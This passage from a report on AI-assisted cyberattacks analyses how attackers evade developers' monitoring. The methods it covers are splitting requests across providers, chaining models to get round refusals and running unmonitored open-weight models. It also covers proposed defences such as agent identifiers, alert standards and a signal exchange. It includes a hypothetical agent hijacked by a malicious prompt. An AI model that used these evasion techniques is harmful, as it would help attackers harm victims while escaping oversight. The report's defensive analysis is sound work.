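Amazon described the campaign publicly on 20 February, two days after the last recorded activity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* notes that the attack did not involve AWS infrastructure. As in Mexico, the public account came from a company that had developed neither model.

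### How much splitting can hide

Splitting an attack between several developers' models helps the attacker most when each request looks almost harmless. In the earlier example of a sequential test, 150 slightly suspicious requests from one attacker raised the estimated probability of an attack to 94 per cent. If the attacker sends 50 of them to each of three developers, each developer's estimate reaches only 0.12 per cent.

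None of the three would raise an alarm at that level, so sharing alarms would not help. They would have to share much weaker suspicions, including suspicions about many honest customers. Under the limit in that example, up to about 8,500 of every million honest accounts could at some point look as suspicious as the attacker's.

An attacker can also get round a model's refusals by having a weaker, less restricted model break a forbidden task into innocent-looking parts and giving the hardest ones to a stronger model. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones and colleagues, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, which divided the writing of malicious code between Llama 70B and Claude 3 Opus. The combination succeeded 43 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for the models in isolation. Both models are now old, so the figures may not hold for current ones,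 but a developer that sees only the innocent-looking parts still has difficulty recognising the attack.

### Models that no developer monitors

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it. Its developer cannot monitor the downloaded copies, ban their users or withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. A cloud company that hosts a copy might notice suspicious activity, but an attacker with suitable hardware can run the model on their own machines.

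The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far these models lag behind closed ones in July 2026. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two open-weight models attempted 70 short security tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network:

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap in release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
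| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated attack | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

AISI puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. AISI made little effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The simulated network had no active defenders, and AISI considers the comparison on that network weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

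The gap between closed and open-weight models roughly limits how long developers can monitor the most capable attackers. When a new ability first appears in a closed model, an attacker who wants it has to use a service that the developer can monitor. A few months later, an open-weight model may offer the same ability without monitoring. Developers can therefore count on seeing an attack only if it needs an ability less than about half a year old.

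If the gap had stayed the same, an open-weight model would have matched Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, between August and November. AISI warned against assuming this because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances, and a later test supports its caution. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on writing exploits for 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but did much worse than the leading US models, which averaged about 76 per cent. Its safeguards also did not stop it from helping with attacks.

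However, most attackers cannot use the full abilities of the best closed models. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 routes flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8. An unmonitored open-weight model as good as Opus 4.8 would therefore give a typical attacker about as much help as Fable 5.1. For that attacker, the gap between open-weight and closed models is smaller than a comparison of their full abilities suggests.

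Some open-weight models are also cheaper. AISI estimates that a long run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers who use stolen keys gain little from lower prices, and the operators in Anthropic's September report still chose Claude. Developers will probably still see many attacks, but they cannot assume that they see the most careful attackers.

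### Detection-in-depth

In May 2026, Mittelsteadt and colleagues proposed a framework, detection-in-depth, to address three challenges: agents can change their behaviour to evade existing detectors, attackers can spread one attack over several companies' models and platforms, and agents may attack many industries at once. No single company can solve all three, so the framework combines several kinds of detection.

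The framework divides the work into discovery, analysis and coordination. In discovery, defenders create signals that reveal agents, for instance by requiring them to identify themselves. In analysis, they work out whether the activity is hostile and which techniques and models it uses. In coordination, organisations compare findings to see whether separate incidents belong to one campaign. If an agent attacked the furniture retailer, the retailer's logs might show fast activity from an unknown agent (discovery), an analyst might find that the agent had used a stolen password (analysis), and a bank might report the same tool (coordination).

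This is a useful way to find gaps in a defence, but nobody has tested its principles as a whole. Two of its five proposed mechanisms, decoys and AI triage, can help an organisation even if no others adopt them. The other three depend on many organisations taking part.

### Identifiers for agents

Mittelsteadt and colleagues illustrate agent identifiers, a type of verifiable credential, with a hypothetical hospital whose agent submits claims to an insurer. The hospital registers the agent, which receives a signed token containing its identifier, owner, model and permitted tasks. The insurer's server checks the signature, then checks a registry to confirm that the identifier is still valid. When the agent also requests a patient's past insurance records, the insurer sees that its permitted tasks don't include this, blocks the request and contacts the hospital. The hospital then discovers that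 a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent.

For agent identifiers to work, companies that supply agents have to issue them, operators of critical infrastructure have to demand them, and somebody has to run a trustworthy registry. The researchers expect voluntary adoption to be slow, so they want governments to require or subsidise identifiers, starting with healthcare and finance. The companies also need a common format, because several incompatible ones exist. Cloudflare's identifies the organisation behind an agent but not the individual agent.

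Attackers have no reason to register their agents, and the researchers accept that most agents running on attackers' own models would have no identifier. They argue, however, that its absence would itself be a warning. The value of that warning depends on how many legitimate agents have an identifier. Suppose that agents contact the insurer 100,000 times a day, and that ten of these contacts are malicious and lack an identifier. If 30 per cent of the legitimate contacts have one, a contact without one has a 0.014 per cent chance of being malicious, hardly more than the 0.01 per cent for all contacts. If 99 per cent have one, the chance rises to about 1 per cent.

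Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect benefits once a plurality of agents have identifiers. That may be enough to track hijacked agents like the hospital's, but it is far too small a share to make a missing identifier suspicious.

Attackers can also avoid the check. An agent that works through an ordinary web browser may look like a human visitor, and one that breaks in through a software flaw may never reach the part of the system that requires identification.

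### A common format for alerts

A common alert format would specify what a developer reports after finding an attack, and how soon. It needs less cooperation than identifiers, because a single developer can start using it and anyone can read the result. Mittelsteadt and colleagues complain that current reports often arrive late, rarely include specific indicators, name a product but not the model version, and make claims about automation without defining them. The dispute over GTG-1002 involved several of these faults.

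Under the proposed standard, an alert would name the exact model, describe the harness and any jailbreak, and state how much of the attack the AI had carried out. Each alert would have a human-readable and a machine-readable version. The researchers suggest that an industry body such as the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after the Model Context Protocol, write the first version of the standard, and that an established standards body such as NIST could take over later.

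They would give low priority to network addresses and file fingerprints, which an agent can change quickly, and emphasise the attacker's techniques and tools. This makes sense for catching the next attack, but it undervalues addresses and fingerprints as a way to find past ones. Critics of the GTG-1002 report objected that it left these indicators out. An old address usually remains in a victim's archived logs even after the attacker has switched to a new one.

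Attackers can read public alerts without taking part in the alert system, and have their agents adapt. Developers could first send the details privately to organisations that can act on them, then publish them soon afterwards. This gives those organisations a head start, but leaves out everyone else until the details are published.

### An exchange for signals

The most ambitious proposal is an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, in which model developers and cloud companies would pool signs of attacks. The exchange would look for connections between these signs, warn likely victims and help its members act together. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want it to include small and large developers from many countries, and to protect the public as well as its members.

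Two existing schemes are good evidence that companies will share data on a large scale. The Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to fight fraud, has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60 per cent of the signals it shares are new to the organisations that receive them. In the American CRISP programme, which covers about 70 per cent of the North American electricity market, devices at electricity companies automatically send network data to a central team. These figures do not measure how many frauds or intrusions the sharing prevented.

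In the Mexican case, an exchange might have revealed that an Anthropic account and an OpenAI account were both handling data from the same government servers. But if members shared only confirmed attacks, the exchange would have received nothing until a member had recognised the campaign.

The researchers therefore say members may have to share raw activity data almost immediately. That conflicts with the privacy promises developers have made to businesses. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, for example, Anthropic's staff cannot see which company an attacker is targeting, so they could not share that information with an exchange.

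Sharing weak suspicions would also produce false matches. Suppose three developers each submit 8,500 legitimate accounts that look slightly suspicious, and each account concerns one of 100,000 companies, chosen at random. About 60 groups of three accounts, one from each developer, would concern the same company by chance. An exchange would need a second connection between the accounts, such as the same unusual harness, before it treated a match as a likely campaign.

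An attacker could avoid the exchange by using a model from a developer that had not joined, or by running an open-weight model on private hardware. International membership matters because, if the FortiGate attacker used DeepSeek's own service, an exchange without DeepSeek would have missed the reconnaissance. The Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group that shares security information, has only American members and excludes cloud companies that do not develop frontier models.

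### What companies and governments share now

Some of this sharing already happens informally. Anthropic says it gave intelligence to authorities and industry partners, where appropriate, in the cases it described in September 2026. Its report lists indicators of compromise for the Russian group GTG-20006 and names the group's malware. It also links the group's attacks on hotel Wi-Fi to a method that Microsoft had described in July as CaptiveCrunch, so defenders can combine the two companies' findings.

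Governments share some information too. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together, which showed what the model can do but not who is misusing it. In 2025, the US government proposed an AI information-sharing centre led by the Department of Homeland Security. Mittelsteadt and colleagues still described it as a proposal in May 2026, and worried that a centre run by one country would see too little of a global threat.

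The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and many other organisations signed an open letter in August warning that little time is left to strengthen cyber defences, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*.

Evidence that companies send information is easier to find than evidence that the information stops attacks. The Mexican case is one of the clearer examples of a company using what it received, since Anthropic banned accounts after Gambit presented its findings. But Gambit first published them on 24 February, after the campaign had ended. The bans came too late to protect the nine agencies, though they may have protected later victims.

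### Objections to sharing more

Privacy is the most obvious objection. Prompts can contain medical records, trade secrets or an employee's name, and European law requires companies to keep personal data to a minimum. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest methods such as secure multi-party computation, which lets several companies calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. Two developers could use it to learn that their suspicious accounts share a target without revealing what their other accounts target. Exchanging hashes would be less private, because anyone could hash a list of known domain names and look for matches. The stronger methods need more computing power and, according to the researchers, are not yet widely used.

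Competition law is a problem because the members would be rivals. If Anthropic and OpenAI jointly cut off a security firm that competes with their own products, the firm might reasonably suspect a commercial motive. Banks already share threat information through a body with members in more than 70 countries, so the legal problems can be overcome. Clear limits would help, such as a rule that members may share evidence of attacks but must decide separately whom to ban.

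Companies also fear lawsuits if shared data leaks or an accusation proves false. The researchers want governments to consider legal protection for companies that share, and note that the future of the main American law on such sharing is uncertain. Protection that is too broad would remove a reason to check the evidence. A law could protect companies that share suspicions in good faith, but still hold companies responsible for acting on a suspicion without checking it.

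Wrong suspicions do more harm when others copy them. If ten developers each wrongly banned one in 10,000 honest security testers, independently of each other, and automatically copied each other's bans, a tester who used all ten would have about a one in 1,000 chance of losing every account. The ten bans could look like independent confirmations even though they all came from one mistake.

The developers could reduce this risk by sharing the evidence and its original source, setting an expiry date for each suspicion, and telling every recipient when they correct a mistake. Each recipient would then decide for itself, and could limit the account's riskiest tools while it checked the evidence.
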